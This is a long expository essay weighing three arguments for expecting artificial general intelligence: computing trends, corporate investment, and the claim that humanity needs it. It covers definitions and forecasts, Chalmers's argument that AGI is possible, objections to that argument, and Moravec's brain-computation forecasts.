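# Arguments for expecting AGI: computing trends, corporate investment, and the claim that humanity needs it

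## The three arguments and what each would have to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level across many fields. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of AGI forecasts for the American policy research organisation RAND, uses this definition. Informed people disagree about whether such AI is decades away, a year away or already available.

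People who expect AGI usually give some mixture of three reasons. First, computing power has grown exponentially for more than fifty years. Second, some of the world's richest companies have strong motives to build AGI and are paying for the attempt. Third, they reason that nothing seems to forbid AGI and that humanity may need it. Each argument is easier to judge with its premises written out.

The argument from trends:

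1. The computation that a given sum of money buys has grown exponentially for over fifty years.
2. It will keep growing at something like that rate.
3. With enough computation, researchers can make a machine that is generally intelligent.

Therefore AGI will arrive, at roughly the time when enough computation becomes affordable.

Premise 1 describes a past trend, and premise 2 is a prediction that the trend will continue. Premise 3 is a claim about intelligence, so data on chip prices can't confirm it.

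The argument from investment:

1. Large firms have strong reasons to build AGI and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the computing it would need.
2. Firms do not spend on that scale without good grounds to expect success, and soon enough to earn the money back.

Therefore AGI will probably arrive, and fairly soon.

The argument from corporate investment treats spending as what Sarma and colleagues call an "implicit forecast", so it is only as reliable as the judgement of the people who approve the spending.

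The argument from reason is really two arguments, with different premises and different conclusions. One half is about possibility:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and it produces general intelligence.
2. No law of nature prevents a machine from doing what the brain does.

Therefore AGI is possible.

The other half is about need:

1. Humanity faces threats, such as nuclear war and climate change, that it may not overcome with the means it has.
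2. AGI would help against those threats more than any lesser tool could.
3. That help would outweigh the dangers that AGI itself would bring.

Therefore people should build AGI.

Someone can accept either half and reject the other. For example, a philosopher may be certain both that machines can think and that nobody should build a thinking machine.

### Four conclusions

Together, the three arguments lead to four claims: AGI is possible, someone will build it, it will come soon, and people should build it. People who say "AGI is coming" may mean any of the first three, and their tone often implies the fourth.

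The first three claims are nested. If AGI will come soon, then it will come, and if it will come, then it is possible. Evidence for a stronger claim therefore also supports the weaker ones, but not the reverse. For example, physics does not rule out a road tunnel under the Bering Strait, but nobody has dug one.

The fourth claim is separate from the others. A pressing need is poor evidence that a remedy is coming. Smallpox killed people for many centuries before anyone had a vaccine. People who expect AGI soon also do not necessarily welcome it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will probably be able to take over AI research from people in 2027, and they therefore call for companies to pause or slow down.

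The table shows what each argument could support if its premises were true.

| Argument | AGI is possible | Someone will build it | It will come soon | People should build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | Takes it for granted | Yes, if computation is the missing ingredient | Yes, if the amount needed is known and near | No bearing |
| Investment | Weakly: well-placed people believe it | Yes | Yes, if the firms have judged well | No bearing |
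| Reason: nothing forbids it | Yes | Removes one obstacle | No bearing | No bearing |
| Reason: humanity needs it | Takes it for granted | Weakly: need is a motive | No bearing | Yes |

Of the three arguments, only the claim that humanity needs AGI bears directly on whether AGI is desirable. Chip prices and data centres therefore don't support the case for wanting it.

### What counts as AGI

All four claims depend on what "AGI" means. The definition at the head of this section concerns performance at tasks. It does not require the machine to have its own goals, be conscious, or have already changed the economy. It also does not specify how much work is "most" or whether physical work counts. RAND (2025), in a study with the Centre for Future Generations, counted only cognitive work and judged that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier.

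Sarma and colleagues describe eight definitions of AGI in use. Some set a different kind of threshold, such as the ability to pursue complex goals without human direction or to automate nearly all of AI research. One, from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, grades a system on ten areas of human cognition and gives a percentage instead of setting a task. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps.

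The forecast date for AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined. "High-level machine intelligence" means that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, while "full automation of labour" means that machines could take over every occupation. The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about both in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of full automation of labour by 2098.

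That 56-year gap is odd, because if machines did every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not take over. The researchers who ran the survey say they do not know why the gap is so large. Part of it must come from the wording of the questions, which is one reason to treat both dates as uncertain. Other reasons are that only about a tenth of the people invited replied, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, and the answers were more than eighteen months old when they were published.

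The third definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts and experienced forecasters. It requires AGI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median forecast for AGI in the spring of 2026 was 2050.

Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, though. Lifland and colleagues use a stricter standard than the panel's, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, yet they give it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. Since the harder target has the earlier date, the two groups must disagree about more than definitions. They also had different evidence, because the panel answered about six months earlier, before the measurements of faster progress that led Lifland and colleagues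 to change their forecast. Comparing forecasts from roughly the same crowd is a fairer test of how much the definition matters. In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and a "general" one in November 2030.

A forecast of AGI can't be checked if it doesn't define AGI. Lee makes this complaint about the 2026 *State of AI Report*, an investor's annual review whose last prediction is "AGI 2027". Announcements that AGI is already here have the same problem. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Huang had offered a modest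 standard earlier in the year. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, an AI agent would qualify if it created a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

Testing the model does not settle whether it is AGI, because no test of AGI is generally accepted. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments to work out their rules. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The organisers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

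Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the term originally meant flexible competence in novel situations, and that defining it by economically useful tasks weakens it. The term's history only partly supports this. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. He also separates breadth of ability from level of ability, which the term now tends to combine. For example, the first large language models were general but barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task.

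*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) goes further and treats AGI as a contested concept that rival parties knowingly define to their own advantage. More evidence about what the machines can do would not end such a dispute. The economic definition is still practical for judging the three arguments, because completed work is what firms hope to sell and what humanity might need.

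### Existence, use and effect

Even once AGI is defined, "when AGI arrives" could refer to three moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability exists, when it is deployed and when it transforms society. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that made the system. Deployment comes when people build it into widely used products and ways of working. Transformation begins when the effects show up in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

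The gaps between these stages can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. The delay may be shorter for AI, because software spreads faster than wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch) and a capable enough AI might help with its own adoption. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no great effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

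Many forecasters expect a gap. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement describes a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, experienced forecasters and members of the public about growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Even in the rapid case, every group except the AI specialists expected the economy to grow by no more than 4% a year. Klement suspects the specialists of promoting their own field. They may also know more about what is coming, and the survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

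Each of the three arguments has to show that AGI will reach a different stage. The argument from trends has to show that AGI will exist somewhere, given enough computation. The argument from investment has to show that it will be deployed, because firms recover their money from customers. The argument from need has to show that it will transform society, since even a brilliant system in a laboratory does nothing for the climate until people act on what it produces. This last argument is the most demanding, even before considering whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

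### Fifty years of doubling

The argument from trends depends on arithmetic about "compute", AI researchers' term for the amount of computation used to train or run a system. They count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations per second. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The law doesn't cover speed or cost, though for decades both improved as the number of components grew.

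A quantity grows exponentially when it always takes the same time to double. If the doubling time is *T* years, the quantity multiplies by 2 to the power *t*/*T* in *t* years. If computing capacity doubles every two years, it doubles 25 times in fifty years, so a computer at the end of the period can do 2 to the power 25, or 33,554,432, times as much as one at the start. Half of that final capacity is added in the last two years, so exponential growth often looks sudden even to people who have lived through it.

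Small differences in the doubling time matter a great deal over fifty years. Doubling every three years would give a factor of about 104,000, while doubling every eighteen months would give about 11 billion. The compute used to train leading AI models has grown much faster than Moore's law, largely because companies have bought more chips as well as better ones. Sarma and colleagues put the growth at four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, compute doubles every six months, so 25 doublings take twelve and a half years.

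This arithmetic doesn't show what the computation can do. A payroll program on a machine 33 million times as fast still only calculates payroll. For some problems, even the extra speed helps little. Suppose a planner has a computer check every combination of projects on a list to find the best selection. Each added project doubles the number of combinations. If the first machine could check all the combinations for 30 projects in an hour, its successor, fifty years and 25 doublings later, could do so for 55 projects in an hour.

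The argument therefore needs premise 3 to connect compute with ability. The best candidates for that connection are scaling laws, formulas fitted to measurements that relate an AI model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. They have held over a wide range, but they predict error, and Sarma and colleagues call the relation between such measures and general intelligence unclear. In an October 2025 talk reported by R&D World, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, called scaling laws "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", rather than properties of the universe. Such observations can stop holding.

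Marcus is right about what kind of thing a scaling law is, but his claim that the returns to scale had already begun to fade has held up poorly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected slower progress. That record gives some support to premise 3. Counting doublings could not have provided this evidence, because it comes from observing what the systems did.

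## David Chalmers's argument that nothing in principle prevents AGI

More computation leads to AGI only if a machine can be generally intelligent in the first place. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for work on consciousness, defends that possibility in the first part of *The Singularity* (2010). The paper is mainly about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, but the explosion can't start without this premise:

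There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers defines "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and he judges intelligence only by behaviour. This lets him set aside an objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that even a working emulation of a brain might have no mind. A machine that did everything a person can do would count as AI by this definition even if it felt and understood nothing. The economic definition of AGI also concerns only performance, so considering only behaviour weakens the argument little.

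"Before long" means within centuries. A "defeater" is anything that stops people, or other intelligent systems, from using a capacity to create intelligent systems.

### Emulation and evolution

Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise. One starts from the brain:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.

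Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine, in this sense, is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers supports premise 2 by claiming that a simulation can match physical processes to any degree of accuracy, and by pointing to steady progress in biology and computing. Premise 3 is close to true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation reproduces the brain's behaviour.

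The other argument starts from natural history:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long.

Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution works without intelligence or foresight. Engineers have both, so they should be able to get the same result much faster. Chalmers suggests adding to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks evolution needed divine help or extraordinary luck then has to reject premise 1 openly.

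Neither argument depends on which method eventually works. Chalmers thought that emulation, machine learning and artificial evolution were all possible routes, but he doubted that anyone would succeed by writing an AI's program by hand.

### What could stop people who are able to build it

Chalmers divided defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war that wrecks computer manufacturing or a shortage of energy or money for research. Motivational defeaters, which he thought were more likely, concern what people want. People might not care to build AI, or governments might prevent it by legal, financial or military means.

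Even with this clause, Chalmers's prediction could be false, because a defeater only blocks the use of a capacity. If well-funded researchers worked in peace for a thousand years and still could not find a way to build AI, Chalmers would be wrong.

The clause about defeaters does weaken the conclusion, though. Chalmers assumes that people will do something if they are able to, want to enough and are in favourable circumstances. Because the clause covers motives and circumstances, the premise is only that people will be able to build AI within centuries. This is a stronger claim than that AGI is possible, but a weaker one than that someone will build it. As the philosopher Jesse Prinz points out, the conclusion is only as likely as defeaters are unlikely. Chalmers accepts that facts about AI alone can't settle how likely defeaters are.

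### Sam Harris's shorter version

Many more people have encountered the argument in a TED talk by the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris (2016), *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* Harris says that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is coming must find a fault in one of three assumptions: that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their intelligent machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest level possible.

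The third assumption matters for superintelligence, but the argument for AGI needs only the first two. Harris supports the first much as Chalmers does, by observing that brains are made of atoms and can think. He says the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress at all will eventually be enough.

Continued progress does not guarantee that machines will reach human ability. If researchers closed half of the remaining gap every decade, they would make progress in every decade but never close it. Harris must also assume that the steps do not shrink in this way. Chalmers takes diminishing returns seriously, at least for the later stages of his argument, and calls them perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

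Harris also leaves out Chalmers's motivational defeaters, the possibility that people might decide not to build AI even though they could. His serious answers to what could stop progress are a nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid impact, which are all situational. He assumes the value of intelligence guarantees that people will continue, and says there is "no brake to pull". His conclusion that AI will come unless civilisation collapses is therefore stronger than Chalmers's, but he gives less argument for it.

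### Objections to the brain as a machine

The most direct way to reject the emulation argument is to deny its first premise. A dualist may hold that the mind is not physical and affects the brain in ways no machine could copy. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this one. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

Other critics appeal to mathematics. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that such a statement is true, even though a machine following the rules cannot prove it. He concluded that human minds are more than machines. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a similar argument and suggested that the brain relies on quantum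 processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

This reasoning has a gap. Gödel's method shows only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a machine can prove that too. The person does better than the machine only by knowing that the rules are consistent. This may be easy for a short list of axioms, but the rules describing a whole human mind would be enormously complicated, and nobody has shown that a person could check them for contradictions. Human beliefs may also be inconsistent, in which case the theorem would not apply to them.

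Chalmers has a different reply, which works even if Penrose is right. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism. If the brain depends on special quantum processes, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same processes, and AI in Chalmers's sense doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. AGI would still be possible, but the argument from trends would be weaker, because fifty years of progress in ordinary chips would be progress in the wrong kind of machine.

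Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, objected in 1972 that human intelligence rests on tacit skill. An experienced driver doesn't look up rules for joining a motorway and couldn't write down a complete set. If intelligence is mostly like this, a program made of explicit rules will never have it. Chalmers replies that Dreyfus's argument leaves room for machines that work in other ways, such as networks of simple connected units. That reply has become stronger since 2010, because today's leading AI systems are networks of this kind and learn most of their abilities from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Dreyfus was largely right about the method that dominated AI in 1972, but his objection doesn't refute the claim that the brain is a machine.

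### Whether anyone could copy it

A critic can also accept that the brain is a machine but deny that anyone will be able to emulate it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who are strict materialists, argue this in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They say that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a person in a changing environment. Simulating a brain from the laws of physics, for example, would require specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with everything around them that affects them.

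Landgrebe and Smith also doubt that a machine could get around this by learning from data, because human life is "non-ergodic". In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The two can differ in a gamble where each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a typical player who keeps going has about as many wins as losses, and a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. The average across players is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to almost any one of them. Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems are harder still, so the data used to train a machine will never match the situations it later has to deal with.

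Landgrebe and Smith's argument is a good reason to doubt that a particle-by-particle copy of a brain is coming, but a weaker reason to think that AGI is impossible. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a reply to their earlier book, argues that they establish only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and that a perfect model may not be necessary. Chalmers's argument requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith's point about data also applies to people, who learn from a past that never quite matches their future and still act intelligently. They would need to show that brains cope with novelty in a way that no machine could.

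### How much evolution's success proves

The evolutionary argument does not depend on copying the brain. If evolution, a blind process, produced a design for general intelligence, many designs may work, and engineers might find a different one.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identify a problem with this inference. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might require so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1,000. Either way, every species able to ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that it evolved on its own planet. We therefore seem unable to infer anything about the difficulty from the fact that it happened here. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence is available only to observers for whom things turned out a certain way.

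How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a fair coin. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that exists. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

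The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. It multiplies the odds of that view by about 10 to the power 1,000, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved doesn't change the odds.

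The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not that they will find it anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent along separate branches, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If complex learning and tool use evolved several times, evolving them from a simple nervous system can't have required extraordinary luck.

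This evidence has limits. All these animals inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once, so luck could have played a large part before their lineages split. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that can't scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can't be extended into a scientist. And there is no second example of human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented one by occupying the niche first and driving their closest relatives extinct.

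The timing of evolution provides another clue about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Suppose someone has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and you hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. Some of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour, but in successful attempts these hard locks all take about the same time on average, and about as much time is left at the end. The more hard locks there are, the less time should remain. Earth had perhaps a billion habitable years left when humans appeared. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, if evolution had needed seven steps that would each normally take longer than a planet's habitable life, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. Hundreds of such steps are therefore very unlikely. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million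 years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. But it cannot rule out a single step of almost any difficulty.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument still has strong support under one rule and perhaps moderate support under the other. The selection effect weakens the second premise, that people can match evolution's achievement "before long". The claim that AGI is possible is unaffected, because the existence of brains shows that matter can be generally intelligent, however lucky evolution was.

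Repeating evolution on a computer would not be a quick way to repair that premise. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached about 10¹⁶. If computing power grew tenfold every 6.7 years, as they assumed, a century of progress would multiply it by about 10¹⁵, which would only just reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could search more efficiently than evolution did, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the requirement by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

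### A theorem against learning from human behaviour

Modern developers train systems on examples, many of them records of what people have written and done, rather than rerunning evolution. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof that this approach cannot produce human-like intelligence in practice. They accept that cognition is a form of computation and that a machine could have it in principle. But they claim that creating such a machine is "intractable", meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it.

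Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Ingenia can use any method of machine learning, including ones nobody has invented yet, and has perfect data. Each item pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour that a person might show in it. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a set length, that does slightly better than guessing:

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*(*s*)] ≥ |*B*(*s*)| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

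Here *B*(*s*) is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation *s*, and *B* is the set of all behaviours. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin may shrink as *n*, the length of the situation's description, increases, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible in the same sense.

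The proof links this task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem computer scientists already knew to be intractable. Each example in that problem consists of a string of bits and a one-bit answer. Either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to determine which is true. If Ingenia had a reliable learning method, one could solve this problem by running the method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Since no efficient procedure can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, Ingenia's method can't exist.

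The last step assumes that no fast method solves the problems computer scientists call NP-hard. Specialists widely believe this, but it was still unproven when Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, reviewed such arguments in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that anything AI companies build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

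Guerzhoy had already found a more serious problem than the unproven assumption. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that the proof uses the same symbol for two different things. In the description of the task, the examples come from human behaviour, but in the proof they may come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players, for instance, make legal moves. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn every pattern of this general kind, which researchers had known since the 1980s, but it does not show that human behaviour is unlearnable.

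To make the error obvious, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the same proof would show that no computer could learn to label the pictures, which computers learned to do years ago. It would also show that no computer could learn to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above a fixed level, which is trivial.

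This objection to the proof as it stands seems decisive. A repaired version would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also need to account for learning systems' built-in tendencies, which make some patterns much easier to learn than others. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable.

Even a sound version would block only one route to AGI. It would not apply to emulating a brain, or to a system that learned by trial and error to do valuable work in an unhuman way. Van Rooij and colleagues sometimes make the broader claim that creating human-level cognition is inherently intractable, which makes evolution relevant again. Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process is supposed to be able to tractably produce creatures with human-level language, then the existence of such creatures means either that the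 supposedly hard problems have fast solutions after all or that Earth was exponentially lucky. Guerzhoy finds the first easier to believe. The second is Shulman and Bostrom's unlucky universe, in which observers would still find themselves on the one planet where intelligence evolved. That view is coherent, but it is a lot to accept in order to claim that AGI is out of reach.

### What follows about dates

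None of these objections shows that AGI is impossible, and the existence of human brains is still strong evidence that it is possible. The argument provides much less evidence about when AGI might arrive.

Chalmers chose "within centuries" to be cautious, and he lists bolder predictions by earlier writers. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. All of them could have accepted both of Chalmers's arguments, and so could someone who expects AGI in 2200. Prinz took the time frame to mean that superintelligence would not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now living, but "within centuries" sets only a latest date and is compatible with superintelligence arriving next year.

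In 2010, Chalmers guessed that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, though he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought that the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The forecasters who now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 don't dispute his premises, but they disagree with these judgements about the state of the field because they have seen sixteen more years of results. The brain was as much a machine in 1910 as it is today, so that fact can't show that AGI is near. A forecast needs something that changes over time, such as the price of computation, and an estimate of how much computation intelligence requires.

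## Hans Moravec's 1998 forecast from fifty years of computing progress

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computation the brain performs and forecast when a computer that powerful would cost only $1,000. He predicted the 2020s, so his forecast can now be checked.

### Moore's law and the cost of computation

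Moore's law began as a forecast about manufacturing costs. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more components but also makes a defective chip more likely. So at any time, some number of components minimizes the cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put this number at 50, said it had been doubling about every year, and predicted it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated from only five data points.

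The yearly doubling continued for those ten years. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then broke down the growth since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times as large, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times as densely. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but the total increase was about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design, which had removed wasted space. He thought better design could add at most another factor of four, so he predicted that by 1980 the number of components would double only every two years. The familiar form of Moore's law comes from this correction, which he could not have made just by extending his original line.

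The economist William Nordhaus (2007) studied the cost of computation in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. He collected data on 253 devices and compared them with a person who needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006.

Almost all of that fall came after the mid-1940s. Before then, computing improved by around 3% a year, probably no faster than the economy as a whole. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan in four of five contests.

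Progress since then has been only loosely exponential, because the rate has varied a lot. Nordhaus estimated that the computation a dollar bought doubled about every 18 months in the decade after 1945, about every three years in the decade after 1975, and every eleven months in the decade after 1985. He left the cause of the slowdown open. Moravec published his forecast shortly after the fastest of these decades.

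### From the retina to a $1,000 brain

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It is a part of the brain whose function researchers understand fairly well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. His calculation went as follows:

1. The retina sends signals to the rest of the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
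2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the whole brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.
4. Humanlike machines will make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which Moravec took to mean about $1,000 for the machine's "brain".

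Finally, the forecast depends on how quickly computing power gets cheaper. In the book chapter *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) put personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997. They needed to become about a million times as powerful, which takes 20 doublings. That would happen around 2017 if computing power kept doubling every year, or around 2027 if each doubling took 18 months, as was typical in the 1980s.

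Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third would have sounded plausible too if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much power to win.

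The third step is the weakest, because the rest of the brain may not work like the retina. The result also depends on whether one scales by volume, as Moravec did, or by number of neurons. He gave the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's 1,000 MIPS by only 1,000, so matching the brain would take a hundredth of the computing power he estimated.

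The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power without relying on the retina. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10¹⁷ operations a second. He treated this as close to an upper limit because the brain seems to do much of its work redundantly.

A thousandfold disagreement shifts the forecast date by only ten to fifteen years at the growth rates Moravec and Bostrom considered, because a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. The forecast is much more sensitive to whether computing prices will keep falling. Bostrom thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, although he did not say that progress would stop then.

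Ray Kurzweil made a better-known version of this forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by around 2020. He expected machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029, and set 2045 as the date of the "singularity", when machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence. He answered people who expected Moore's law to end by pointing out that computing had already moved from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected another technology to take over when silicon chips reached their limits.

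### What Moravec predicted for 2010

Later writers disagree about what Moravec predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects forecasts based on the brain in general, took him to have predicted human-level AI for 2010, while others say that this was only a date for hardware. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed the estimates himself:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
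|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The year 2010 comes from his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, where he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. (He later recalled the personal computer's price as $10,000.) The supercomputer prediction came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations a second.

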